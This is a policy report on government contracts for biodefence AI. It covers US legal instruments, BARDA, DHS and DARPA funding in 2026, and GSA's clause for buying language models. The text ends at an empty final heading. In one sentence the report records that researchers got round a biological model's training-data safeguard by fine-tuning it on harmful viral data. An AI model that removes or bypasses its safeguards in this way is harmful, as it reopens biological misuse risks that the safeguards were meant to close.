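# Government contracts for AI used in biodefence, and the duties they impose

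## What does a government buy when it buys AI for biodefence?

Biodefence is the work of preventing, detecting and responding to biological threats, whether nature, an accident or an attacker causes them. Governments have paid for it for decades, mostly by funding vaccines, drugs, laboratory tests and disease surveillance. More recently they have begun paying for artificial intelligence (AI) that helps with the same work, such as spotting an outbreak in clinic or sewage data, designing an antibody, or checking an order for synthetic DNA against known dangerous sequences. They pay developers through legal instruments that mostly predate the technology (the US statute that classifies federal agreements dates from 1978). What the government ends up with depends on the instrument and on exactly what it asked for.

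### The terms

US policy defines biodefence broadly. In the White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022), biodefence covers actions to counter biological threats, reduce risks, and prepare for, respond to and recover from incidents, whether the harm is to people, animals, plants or the environment. Testing a city's wastewater for a new virus and stockpiling a drug against anthrax both count. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from ASPR, the preparedness agency of the US health department, lists arms control, biosafety and threat monitoring alongside the development of medicines, and names eighteen federal departments and agencies that take part. The 2022 text is still the reference, and ASPR's *National Biodefense Strategy* gives no later update.

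A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug or diagnostic for use against a biological or similar threat. An antiviral drug for smallpox is one example. *What are Medical Countermeasures?*, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical products, also lists protective equipment such as gloves and respirators.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. Biosecurity specialists already use these models for desk work. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) say they used both for preliminary investigation and to organise material for *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study of how AI and biology are converging. Legislators need a more precise definition, and California based its own on computing power. Under the law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*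 (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model (trained on broad data, designed for general output, adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. This threshold is simple to apply but becomes outdated quickly. The legislature seems to have expected this, since it told a state department to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition.

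A biological AI model learns from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and produces biological predictions or designs. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes a model trained on genomic data that can predict the effects of a genetic variation and support genome-scale design. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), researchers used models trained on proteins during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict the virus's fitness and its escape from immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

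In biosecurity, "dual use" means able to serve both protective and harmful purposes. For example, King and colleagues used AI models trained on millions of natural genomes to design complete bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), as described in a *Science* paper that Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises. Sixteen of the designs worked, and a mixture of them rapidly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural phage. That could become a medicine, but it also means that AI can now compose a working viral genome. In a commentary in the same issue, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke warned that nobody has yet built the governance to steer that ability safely. Defence lawyers use "dual use" to describe technology that suits both civilian and military purposes, as Bowne (2023) does in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security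 Through Collaborative Contracts*, a doctoral thesis on Pentagon contracting. Two negotiators can therefore agree that a model is "dual use" but mean different things by it.

### Five things to pay for

*AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded panel of former policymakers, calls on the United States to invest in AI for disease surveillance and diagnostics, countermeasure development, microbial forensics (tracing a pathogen to its source), model evaluation and safeguards, and the screening of DNA orders. An agreement to fund any of these purposes has to name what the supplier will deliver. For most of them, a funder can choose among five things: the development of a new model, access to a hosted model, a copy of a model's weights, computing capacity, or a product that somebody else's AI helped to make. For example,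 a health ministry that wants an antibody against a newly discovered virus could choose any of the five.

A government can pay a university or a company to develop a model. Over months or years, the developer hands over whatever the agreement lists, which may include training data, code, the trained model, test results and documentation. The government can copy, change and share these items only as the agreement permits. If the agreement does not list the model itself, the government can pay for its entire development and receive only a final report. In either case, the people who know how to retrain the model stay with the developer.

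Access to a hosted model is quicker to arrange. The developer keeps the model on computers it controls, and the ministry's scientists send requests through a web page or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). An interviewee in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), said that a growing number of companies sell biological design services this way, without giving customers the weights or the data. When its subscription ends, the ministry keeps the answers it saved but cannot produce more.

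While the subscription runs, the developer can monitor use, refuse requests and replace the model with a new version. That control makes a subscription attractive when a tool is dangerous in the wrong hands. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiered access based on the tool's risk level, criteria for legitimate users, and ways of verifying them. It argues that managed access reduces illegitimate use and lets overseers see how people use the tool. The same control also makes a government customer dependent on the supplier's continued consent.

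A copy of the weights removes most of that dependence. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that help determine how it turns an input into an output. The ministry can load the file onto its own machines and run the model with no connection to the developer, which suits classified work or patient records. It still has the file when the agreement ends. Whether it may go on using the model depends on the licence, which can be perpetual or for a fixed term, but the developer cannot shut the model off. The developer also can't count on its safeguards surviving. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a model whose training data had been filtered to remove harmful data; researchers got round this safeguard by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on data from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. A developer that hands over weights therefore gives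 up most of its technical means of holding the buyer to agreed uses and has to rely on the contract.

Computing capacity is processor time, in a commercial data centre or on a public supercomputer, for training a model or running large numbers of designs. When the hours run out, the buyer keeps the results of its calculations, but it has hardware only if it bought machines outright. A ministry cannot use the capacity without a model and staff who can run it, so buying capacity alone rarely makes sense.

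The ministry can also buy the antibody and leave the AI to others. It receives doses and keeps the unused ones until they expire. The developer must still show that the antibody works, however it found the molecule. According to the FDA, a sponsor must demonstrate efficacy before approval, but the agency may accept well-controlled animal studies as the evidence of benefit where exposing volunteers to the threat would be unethical. In surveillance, the equivalent is buying alerts from a company that runs its own models on health data. An alert is worth most in the first days, and the buyer keeps a record of it. If the buyer pays only on delivery, the supplier bears the cost when its AI fails. However, the buyer learns little about the model and cannot use it on the next virus.

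### The legal instruments

Under the U.S. Code's *Using procurement contracts* and the two sections that follow it, a US agency must use a procurement contract when its principal purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. When the purpose is to support or stimulate somebody else's work for the public good, the agency must use a cooperative agreement if it expects "substantial involvement" in the work, and a grant if it doesn't.

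An agency that wants to run a protein-design model on its own samples needs a procurement contract. If it wants universities to have a better public model, it makes a grant. If its own scientists will also help choose the training data and test the results, it uses a cooperative agreement instead. The same model weights can therefore come with three sets of conditions. The statute gives agencies some freedom in one direction, by letting them choose a procurement contract in any specific instance where they decide it is appropriate.

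Congress defines an "other transaction" as one that is none of those three. An agency can use one only where Congress has given it the power, and that power has limits. For the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which funds countermeasures for the health department, the U.S. Code's *Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority* requires competition as far as practicable. If the department expects a project to cost it more than $100 million, the Assistant Secretary for Financial Resources must also personally determine in writing that an other transaction is essential to the project's success. In a declared public health emergency, a separate clause overrides the ordinary limits, including the written determination, but still requires competition where practicable.

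| Instrument | When a US agency uses it | Fixed by rule | Open to negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | To acquire goods or services for its own use | Most of the framework: the Federal Acquisition Regulation governs competition and prescribes many clauses | Price, scope, schedule and some licence terms |
| Other transaction | For projects where Congress allows an agreement outside the standard forms | Little: the limits in the authorising statute | Most terms, including milestones, ownership of results and exit |
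| Grant | To support a public purpose without taking part in the work | Much: standard conditions on costs, reporting and audit | Budget and work plan |
| Cooperative agreement | To support a public purpose and take a substantial part in the work | Much the same as for a grant | Budget, work plan and the agency's share of the work |
| Prize | To reward a result that meets a stated test | The funder sets the contest rules in advance | Very little: entrants accept the rules or stay out |
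| Access at no charge | To try or use a system without paying | Few purchasing rules; laws on security, privacy and records still apply | Potentially everything, though the developer's usual terms are the starting point |

The rows of the table overlap somewhat. Under BARDA's statute, for instance, a prize payment is one kind of other transaction. Free access fits the table least well. The procurement section covers acquiring something "by purchase, lease, or barter", and a gift is on its face none of these, though buying something for one dollar is still a purchase. State law can favour one kind of free access. In California, a developer that lets an outside body use a frontier model primarily to evaluate it has not "deployed" the model, so it does not yet have to publish the transparency report that the state requires at deployment.

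Bowne's thesis examines how much these differences matter to AI companies. He surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms and then interviewed some of them. They considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting methods, and they preferred agreements that are negotiated, signed quickly and revised along the way to ones with fixed requirements and rules unfamiliar in the commercial market. Bowne concludes that the Pentagon should make more use of other transactions and that Congress should widen its authority to do so. His evidence covers sellers' preferences and does not show that the government received better systems or kept better terms. He also finished in February 2023, before most of the government's dealings with frontier developers. When terms are negotiable, an agency that drops a clause to avoid scaring off suppliers may lose a protection, and a developer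 may propose limits on use.

### Who pays

BARDA is the closest thing to a dedicated US buyer. Its core task is advanced development, which Congress defines as work that comes mostly after basic and preclinical research. An AI model that designs molecules belongs to an earlier stage. Such a model could be funded under another part of the U.S. Code, which lets the health department pay for "research tools" and defines these to include computer software developed to help discover, develop or manufacture countermeasures. The same law allows BARDA to work through an independent non-profit that uses venture capital methods, but this arrangement lapses after September 2028.

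Most applicants apply to BARDA through a standing call for proposals. They submit a short abstract, and if it is assessed favourably, they may send a full proposal. A panel judges the proposal first on relevance to the programme, second on scientific merit and third on the applicant's capabilities. An "acceptable" rating allows negotiation but doesn't guarantee an award, because BARDA then considers its priorities and budget. The paperwork has space to justify the proposed type of award, so that can be open to discussion too.

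The Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, has chemical and biological defence offices that develop and buy vaccines, detectors and protective gear for the armed forces. Its Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds earlier and riskier research. The Department of Homeland Security works mainly on detection and warning, and a 2022 White House plan made it and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention the leads on rapid analysis, modelling and forecasting of health threats. The national laboratories, most of them under the Department of Energy, are both buyers and suppliers. They operate some of the world's largest supercomputers and carry out research that other agencies pay for. These mandates are a poor guide to present capacity. In a *Washington Post* article listed by Homeland Security Newswire, Ian Duncan reported that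 the administration's biodefence team had dwindled and its new safeguards were running late.

The European Union's Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), a department of the European Commission since 2021, funds and buys countermeasures on behalf of member states. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and foundations launched in 2017, pays for vaccine development around the world. CEPI writes the duties it wants, such as fair access to the resulting vaccines, into its own funding agreements. The US categories do not bind it because it is not a government.

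## Which AI systems for biodefence are public funders paying for?

Public funders announced several AI projects for biodefence in 2026, but most of their payments for specific computing tasks are small prizes. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has offered just under $1 million for software that recognises biological threats in environmental samples. DARPA has paid out $180,000 for tools that help trace where a pathogen came from. BARDA has asked industry how AI might find drugs against Ebola and related viruses, without promising to buy any. The larger sums go to developers of medicines, vaccines and tests, who may or may not use AI to make them.

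### BARDA's request for filovirus drugs

On 18 May 2026, BARDA issued a request for information, *AI-Enabled Discovery of Broad-Spectrum Small-Molecule Inhibitors for Filoviruses* (2026), with answers due by 17 June. Filoviruses are the family that includes the Ebola and Marburg viruses. Small molecules are ordinary chemical drugs, as opposed to antibodies or vaccines, and none is approved for treating a filovirus infection.

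BARDA wants to know whether AI can help design compounds that attack parts of the virus that vary little between species. A candidate would have to work against the Ebola, Sudan and Marburg viruses. The project BARDA has in mind would run from computer design to tests in small animals, and would exclude preventive drugs and drugs made of nucleic acids.

In the request, BARDA asks companies twelve questions and allows five pages for the answers. Several questions cover how the AI generates molecules, how it predicts whether they will bind, how the company checks that chemists can make them, and how laboratory results are used to retrain the AI. BARDA also asks for evidence of past accuracy and a rough estimate of time and cost. One question covers intellectual property in AI-assisted drug design. BARDA does not ask how the developer would prevent misuse of the model or who would hold its weights.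 That is understandable if BARDA expects to receive a drug candidate and leave the model with its developer, and it could still raise both points in a later solicitation.

A request for information is market research to find out what suppliers can do before an agency decides what to ask for, so it commits neither side. BARDA states that the request does not oblige it to issue a solicitation, make an award or pay companies for the time they spend answering. An answer is not a bid and does not commit a company to submit one later. BARDA may use the answers to shape a future call, and it may telephone respondents to clarify them. It treats the answers as confidential, so outsiders will not learn from them what AI drug discovery for filoviruses would cost. No follow-up solicitation has come to light, though one could exist that attracted little notice.

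BARDA moved faster on a conventional vaccine that year. The Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed an Ebola outbreak three days before BARDA issued the AI request. The outbreak turned out to involve Bundibugyo virus, a species the request doesn't name. On 11 June BARDA called for vaccines against it in *Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak Response Vaccines (BundiVx)* (2026). The agency expected to provide about $75 million for one to three awards, and accepted only vaccines built on vesicular stomatitis virus, the carrier used in the only filovirus vaccine licensed in the United States. On 28 October IAVI (2026), a non-profit whose candidate uses that carrier, announced $36 million from BARDA under a contract worth up to $99 million. By then the outbreak had reached 10,060 confirmed cases and 4,887 deaths.

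The comparison is a little unfair, because the vaccine makers could point to a related product that had already protected people, while an AI discovery project would start without a drug candidate. Still, a funder facing an outbreak has good reason to pay first for a method with results in humans, and AI drug discovery for filoviruses has no such results yet.

### How the Rapid Response Partnership Vehicle works

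BARDA issued the filovirus request through its Rapid Response Partnership Vehicle (RRPV), a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that develop countermeasures. Advanced Technology International (ATI, 2023) announced in October 2023 that BARDA had chosen it to manage the consortium under an other transaction agreement. According to the consultancy BDO, BARDA modelled this ten-year arrangement on a Pentagon consortium that the government used during the COVID-19 vaccine effort. BDO puts its funding at $10 billion, which could rise to $100 billion. Those figures cover every kind of product the consortium handles.

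An organisation joins by applying to ATI. When BARDA wants something developed, it publishes a request for project proposals, which only members may answer. The filovirus request was open to non-members because it was only a request for information. Government staff evaluate the proposals and pick the winners. Each winner signs a base agreement with the general terms and receives a project award with its own statement of work and payment schedule. BARDA warns bidders that only ATI, with the approval of the government's agreements officer, can legally commit the money.

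The developer's agreement is therefore with ATI, and most of its terms come from BARDA's own agreement with ATI, which limits what a newcomer can negotiate. Bidders for the Bundibugyo money had to certify in their proposals that they would accept the latest base agreement, even though other transactions have a reputation for flexibility. They could still propose exceptions on data rights. The government expected to receive unlimited rights in everything delivered, unless the statement of work provided otherwise and the government agreed. If BARDA used the same wording for an AI project, the developer would need to check the list of deliverables carefully, because the government could get unlimited rights in any model weights on it.

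In July 2026 the diagnostics company Sapphiros (2026) announced a $12.4 million award through the consortium to develop disposable molecular tests for dangerous pathogens in blood. The award's first period is 24 months. The announcement describes sample collection, biosafety and connected devices but does not mention AI.

### Prizes for detection and attribution

DHS has come closer than BARDA to paying explicitly for an AI system. Its *Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat Challenge* (2026) opened on 8 September and closed on 14 October, with total prizes of $999,990. Entrants must build algorithms that find biological threats in environmental metagenomic data, which come from sequencing all the genetic material in a sample of, for example, air or wastewater. Most detection methods look for a match with a known pathogen, but DHS wants software that can also recognise uncatalogued threats, including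 those designed on a computer.

*DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* (Camden, 2026) describes the contest's three stages. Judges first assess written proposals, then the finalists develop prototypes, and the last stage is a blinded validation, in which the competitors do not know the right answers in advance. Blinding is important because the software is meant to detect unfamiliar organisms, and a detector tuned to familiar data can look excellent until it is tested on a sample from somewhere else. The software must also explain its findings and attach a confidence score, so that officials can decide whether to respond to an alarm.

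On 17 November DHS named eight finalists, including teams from Rice University, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the company Valthos. Each receives up to $10,000, according to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026). Up to three of them will then receive up to $75,000 each and advance to the final. The winner of the final can receive as much as $450,000 and the second-placed team as much as $150,000, while honourable mentions can share up to $74,990. With eight finalists, these maximums total $979,990, so DHS will probably not spend the full advertised sum.

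DHS runs the contest under the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act, the general US law on federal prizes. US citizens aged 18 or over, domestic companies, universities and national laboratories could enter, and they keep full ownership of the intellectual property they bring with them. Under the Act, the government also may not take an interest in intellectual property that entrants create during a contest without their written consent, though it may negotiate a licence. DHS may therefore learn which algorithm works best but still need a licence or a procurement contract to use it in a national detection network.

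DHS has run a smaller contest of this kind before. In 2018 its Science and Technology Directorate announced the winners of a $300,000 competition for ways to uncover emerging biological threats (DHS S&T, 2018). A laboratory at Boston Children's Hospital won the $150,000 grand prize for Pandemic Pulse, a proposed dashboard combining Twitter and Google searches with existing disease-monitoring tools. Both contests reward promising designs, but the prizes would not cover years of operation.

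The department says more money is coming, though none of the statements cited here announces an award. In FedScoop's *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026), Julie Brewer, a senior official in the directorate, describes plans to hire staff and expand testing, with Austin, Miami and Seattle as possible sites. About sixteen detection technologies are already in boxes under the New York subway. DHS had asked industry in May how AI could improve biosurveillance. In July it added the early detection of biological threats to its challenges under the Genesis Mission, a national programme for applying AI to science, according to Intelligence Community News's *DHS S&T announces new Genesis Mission challenges*.

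DARPA's contest ran from March to July 2026 and dealt with attribution, which means working out whether a pathogen arose naturally, escaped from a laboratory or was deliberately engineered. In the final round, teams had 24 hours to search datasets of 600 to 800 terabytes for signs of a release or of manipulation, with very little information about the samples. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory prepared the data to resemble a real investigation, so nobody had to handle a pathogen or reveal sensitive information. Three teams shared the final $90,000, $50,000 of which went to the winners, Crits-Christoph and Hakim.

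In DARPA's *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026), the contest's deputy programme manager says that the best performers improved on current tools by orders of magnitude, but the announcement gives no scores that would let outsiders check this. DARPA asked for computational tools in general, so some of the winning methods may make little use of AI. DARPA also gave the Treangen Lab a distinction for accuracy, which carried no prize money. Todd Treangen is on the Rice team that reached the second stage of the DHS contest, which suggests that the two agencies are drawing on some of the same researchers.

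Five days after the results, Pastør21 AI (2026), another team that DARPA recognised, announced that its genomic software had achieved "awardable" status on a DARPA marketplace. This means that DARPA has assessed the company's video pitch competitively, and a government customer may now choose the product and negotiate an agreement. The company did not announce a buyer.

### A larger prize in which AI is optional

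BARDA is running a much bigger competition for antiviral drugs, the $100 million SMART Antiviral Prize, which it launched in February 2026. According to Fierce Biotech's *HHS launches $100M antiviral prize to develop broad-spectrum therapies*, the organisers hoped to bring together experts in fields including virology, medicinal chemistry and AI. The targets are two virus families that include dengue, Zika, West Nile and chikungunya.

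In August BARDA raised the total to $150 million and named nine first-stage winners, who receive $2.5 million each to improve early chemical leads. The next stage offers up to $52.5 million, which BARDA will pay as teams reach milestones. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) lists the winning institutions and the virus family each will work on, but doesn't identify which of them use AI. BARDA can reasonably be indifferent to whether they do, since it is paying for compounds that stop viruses. But without that information, the $22.5 million awarded so far can't be counted as AI spending, although some of it may well pay for AI-assisted design.

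### Antibody design at Livermore

The Pentagon has also directly funded the use of AI to design drugs, through a programme at Livermore called GUIDE (Generative Unconstrained Intelligent Drug Engineering). The programme's work on COVID-19 antibodies produced one of the best-documented results in the field. When the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, many antibody drugs became much less effective against the virus, including Evusheld, a combination of two antibodies. Finding a replacement from scratch would have taken time, so the researchers tried to repair an existing antibody.

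*Computationally restoring the potency of a clinical antibody against Omicron* (Desautels et al., 2024), published in *Nature*, describes how a team redesigned COV2-2130, the antibody from which one component of Evusheld was derived. The team allowed changes at selected positions in the antibody, which gave more than 10¹⁷ possible sequences. It used machine learning to choose which sequences to examine and simulations to estimate how well each would bind to the SARS-CoV-2 variants, then picked 376 candidates for laboratory testing. The team needed no earlier binding measurements for the redesigned antibodies and no repeated cycles of testing and redesign.

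The best candidate regained its potency against the first Omicron strains and neutralised the older Delta variant better than the original had. It protected mice against the three strains tested, but the paper reports no human trial. This is good evidence that computational methods can restore a known antibody's potency after the virus has changed. It is weaker evidence that they would work against a new pathogen, which may have no known antibody or detailed structure to start from.

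Antibody design has since moved on to that harder problem. Naughton explains in *How to Design Antibodies* that companies including Nabla Bio and Chai Discovery can now design original antibodies on a computer, which no tool could do reliably a year earlier. Researchers can also use BoltzGen, an open-source model whose licence allows commercial use. BindCraft, a method released in 2024, has cut the number of candidates that laboratories must test to find a protein that binds from billions to tens for many targets. However, these studies often count a design as a success even if it probably binds too weakly to be a medicine. A funder starting today could use a free model for the first designs and spend its money on the laboratory work needed to turn a weak binder into a drug.

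The Department of War plans a broader accelerator for medical countermeasures. A contracting notice republished by FedOps describes an "other transaction" agreement with a non-profit partner that would connect private companies with the government and its supercomputers. According to the notice, traditional military acquisition is too slow, taking seven to fifteen years. It does not name the partner or give a sum.

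### NIH money through the Department of War

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, can now pay for countermeasure work through the Department of War's contracting offices. According to *DOW, NIH Sign Agreement on Medical Countermeasures* (Edwards, 2026), NIH and the department signed an agreement in early August 2026. A redacted version became public in September. The agreement rests mainly on the Economy Act, which allows one federal agency to order goods or services from another.

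Under the Department of War and NIH's *Interagency Agreement*, NIH first works with the defence office on a statement of work and a cost estimate, then sends an order with the money attached. The defence office may buy what NIH needs only after receiving the order, using a procurement contract, a grant, a cooperative agreement or an "other transaction". NIH provides a technical team to review the results and has access to all technical and business documents. If the two disagree about what a product should do, NIH decides for civilian uses and the defence office decides for military ones. Either can end the agreement with 180 days' notice.

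The agreement covers drugs, diagnostics and protective equipment against pandemic influenza, emerging diseases, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its stated purpose does not list vaccines, though a separate clause allows the defence office to develop "other medical countermeasures". The provisions on purpose, responsibilities and ordering do not mention artificial intelligence but are broad enough to include it. An AI model for designing antivirals could count as drug research, and software for spotting an outbreak could fit a clause on new technologies for detection and threat assessment.

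The practical change for an AI developer would be which agency it signs with. A university laboratory that expects an NIH grant might instead receive a contract from a defence office, with different standard terms. The agreement doesn't show how often this will happen, because it sets no budget and leaves the amounts to later orders.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The British Ministry of Defence has also used competitions. In January 2025 its Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) was seeking proposals through *Future-Proofing Biosecurity by Strengthening the UK's Microbial Forensic Capability*, which aimed to help investigators determine whether a biological incident was natural or deliberate and learn more about where the material came from. DARPA set a similar problem a year later. DASA's competition is not in itself a purchase of AI, because it was defined by the problem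 and was open to any solution, whether from an AI company or a laboratory with a better chemical test.

It is unclear how much AI the UK Health Security Agency and the EU's HERA have bought for biodefence. Either could buy it as part of a disease-surveillance contract or pay for it indirectly through a vaccine award, and the contract's title might not mention AI.

### Terms that outsiders cannot read

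For most of these projects, the public can see an announcement and perhaps the call for proposals, but not the final agreement. The RRPV base agreement is a partial exception because a company included a copy in a US securities filing. That copy, from the RRPV Consortium, has eighteen articles, including ones on rights in data, inventions, foreign access to technology and disputes. However, a project award can vary the general terms, and neither Sapphiros nor IAVI published its award with its announcement. GUIDE is even harder to examine because the Pentagon pays an Energy Department laboratory for it, and a transfer within the government need not produce the public solicitation and award notice that a commercial contract often does.

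Without a contract's final text, an outsider cannot tell whether the government receives a model's weights or only its results, whether it may share them with another agency, or what it can do if the developer withdraws. No one can calculate a reliable total for AI spending either, because a company that wins money for a drug or a test need not disclose how much of the work it gave to AI. Press releases also overrepresent successes, since companies are quick to announce awards and have little reason to publicise failed projects.

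The table includes the two conventional BARDA awards for comparison.

| Project | Funder and instrument | Sum | Date | What the funder seeks | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filovirus drugs designed with AI | BARDA, request for information | None | May 2026 | Written answers from industry | Closed in June; no known solicitation |
| Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat | DHS, prize | Up to $999,990 | September 2026 | Algorithms that detect known and unknown threats | Eight finalists, with up to $10,000 each |
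| Bio-Attribution Challenge | DARPA, prize | $180,000 | March to July 2026 | Software for tracing a pathogen's origin | Finished; all prizes announced |
| SMART Antiviral Prize | BARDA, prize | $150 million | February 2026; larger since August | Broad-spectrum antivirals, with or without AI | Nine winners, with $2.5 million each |
| GUIDE | Pentagon, funding for a national laboratory | Not known | Results in 2024 | AI-designed antibodies | One redesigned antibody protected mice |
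| Countermeasure accelerator | Department of War, planned other transaction | Not stated | Not stated | Faster prototypes, using national supercomputers | No partner named |
| NIH and Department of War agreement | Interagency agreement | Depends on later orders | August 2026 | Contracting services for countermeasure research | In force; names no AI project |
| UK microbial forensics | DASA, competition | Not known | January 2025 | Ways to establish the origin of an incident | Not known |
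| Blood tests for pathogens (not an AI award) | BARDA, RRPV project award | $12.4 million | July 2026 | Disposable molecular tests | First 24-month period under way |
| Bundibugyo vaccine (not an AI award) | BARDA, development contract | $36 million, up to $99 million | October 2026 | Vaccine doses and a first human trial | Funded; trial still to come |

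## What does the standard US clause for buying language models require of a developer?

Outsiders cannot read most of the agreements behind these projects, but they can read the standard clause under which many federal agencies now buy language models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that other US agencies order from, issued the clause, numbered 552.239-7001, on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. It covers large language models (LLMs), the type of AI that answers prompts in ordinary language. A vendor that accepts the clause may not train its models on the government's data without express permission, must report security incidents within 72 hours, and must delete the data it holds when the contract ends. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service from the vendor. GSA's first draft would also have given the government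 a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", but GSA retreated from that wording in June.

### The White House memoranda behind it

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets purchasing policy, has issued several memoranda on AI. They bind agencies, which must then put matching terms in their vendor contracts. Memorandum M-25-22, on the efficient acquisition of AI, sets a policy against dependence on a single vendor, and Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) connects the clause's exit rules to that policy. Mondaq's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause For Schedule Contracts* (2026) describes the clause's first draft as the latest step in steering agencies towards AI developed in the United States. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to assess the impact of AI they use, and the first draft required vendors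 to supply information for those assessments.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. OMB published Memorandum M-26-04 that December to carry out the order. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the memorandum makes vendors tell agencies how they build, train and modify their models, but bans no particular model. Its exceptions include national security systems that the Pentagon manages and models that an agency acquires under a free open-source licence. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, and GSA published its first full draft of the clause on 6 March.

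GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, a departure from its published regulation approved for a whole category of contracts. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the deviation as essentially policy until GSA rescinds it or codifies it through formal rulemaking. The rulemaking will include another public comment period, for which GSA has given no date. Meanwhile, GSA's contracting officers, who sign and manage its contracts, include the clause in new solicitations and may add it to existing contracts.

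Most vendors will probably encounter the clause through the Multiple Award Schedule, a list of pre-approved vendors that agencies can order from. The Schedule had more than $51.5 billion in sales in fiscal 2024, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Plans Refresh of Major GWACs by End of January*, though only part of that was AI. GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule in an update on 6 November. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start*, written about an earlier draft, explains that vendors have 60 days to accept such an update. A vendor may decline, but GSA may then choose not to extend its contract.

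### When it applies

The clause applies if LLM functionality is a "material feature" of the system the government is buying and Government Data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it. Government Data is, roughly, whatever officials submit to the model and whatever the model produces for them. In *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the law firm Wiley lists chatbots, agentic systems and LLM-enabled document tools among the products covered.

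The clause excludes a contractor's internal systems, such as a chatbot that helps its accounts department, provided the government does not buy or access them. It also excludes products in which the LLM is incidental, which would probably include a laboratory instrument with a chat window for technical help. In both cases the clause is automatically deleted from the contract unless the contracting officer specifies otherwise. Any other duties the contractor has to protect government information remain in force.

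Under these conditions, whether a company has to comply depends on how the government buys its biodefence AI. A company that gives officials a login to a model that reads clinic reports has to comply. It probably doesn't have to if its own analysts use the same model and send officials a finished assessment of the outbreak, even though the government may rely on the model just as heavily.

### Duties while the contract runs

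The vendor may use Government Data to train or improve a model only if the contract expressly authorises it. It also may not use the data to inform advertising or sell them to third parties, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the data must generally stay on agreed premises or in cloud services authorised under FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud products. The contracting officer can consent in writing to another arrangement. The vendor must also keep the data logically separate from other customers' data, using software controls to divide them even if they share hardware.

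GSA added a definition of "Government Usage Context" to address records that look harmless individually. The term covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works, or support a material inference about its non-public activities, workloads or priorities. Suppose a health agency asks a model about anthrax in one city four hundred times in a week. A list of the times and topics of those queries contains no patient data, but it shows what the agency is worried about.

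The clause sets two 72-hour reporting deadlines. A vendor must report a security incident as soon as possible, and at most 72 hours after discovering it, if the incident affects an LLM used in the contract and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of Government Data. The vendor must then send daily updates until it has resolved the incident, and must preserve the evidence for 90 days. It must also report any material violation of the clause within 72 hours of actually knowing about it. A vendor that already reports incidents under FedRAMP can reuse those reports if they contain substantially the same information and reach the contracting officer at the same time.

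The vendor must give 30 calendar days' written notice before a material change such as adding or replacing an LLM. If a model's provider decides to retire it, the vendor must pass this on within five business days of the provider's notice and use its best efforts to offer the successor. The vendor must report within seven calendar days any material change that increases biased output, weakens safety guardrails, or makes answers worse or less truthful. Emergency changes follow separate rules.

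Notice of a new model is especially valuable in disease surveillance. If a new version is better at recognising respiratory illness in doctors' notes, the weekly case count will rise even if the number of sick people hasn't changed. An agency with 30 days' notice can run both versions on the same notes and measure the difference, provided it gets access to the new one early enough.

The vendor must also offer "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". When a system reasons through a problem, retrieves documents or acts as an agent, it must provide a summary of the steps it records. Officials must be able to see this summary in the user interface, if there is one, and obtain it through an API along with an audit trail. The vendor does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning, so an epidemiologist could check which databases an agent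 searched before it raised an alarm, but may not learn why it rated one cluster of cases as more suspicious than another.

The vendor must favour American systems as far as it can, meaning systems that are built and run in the United States, with no foreign government able to control them or compel disclosure of the agency's data. After due diligence, it must disclose whether anyone has modified or configured the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. On its face, that would include changes made to comply with the European Union's AI law. Such changes do not by themselves disqualify the model.

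Finally, the vendor must use reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective, and the model must indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This requirement is sensible for the first week of an outbreak, when almost all information is incomplete or contradictory. The government may run its own automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content".

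### Subcontractors, ownership and exit

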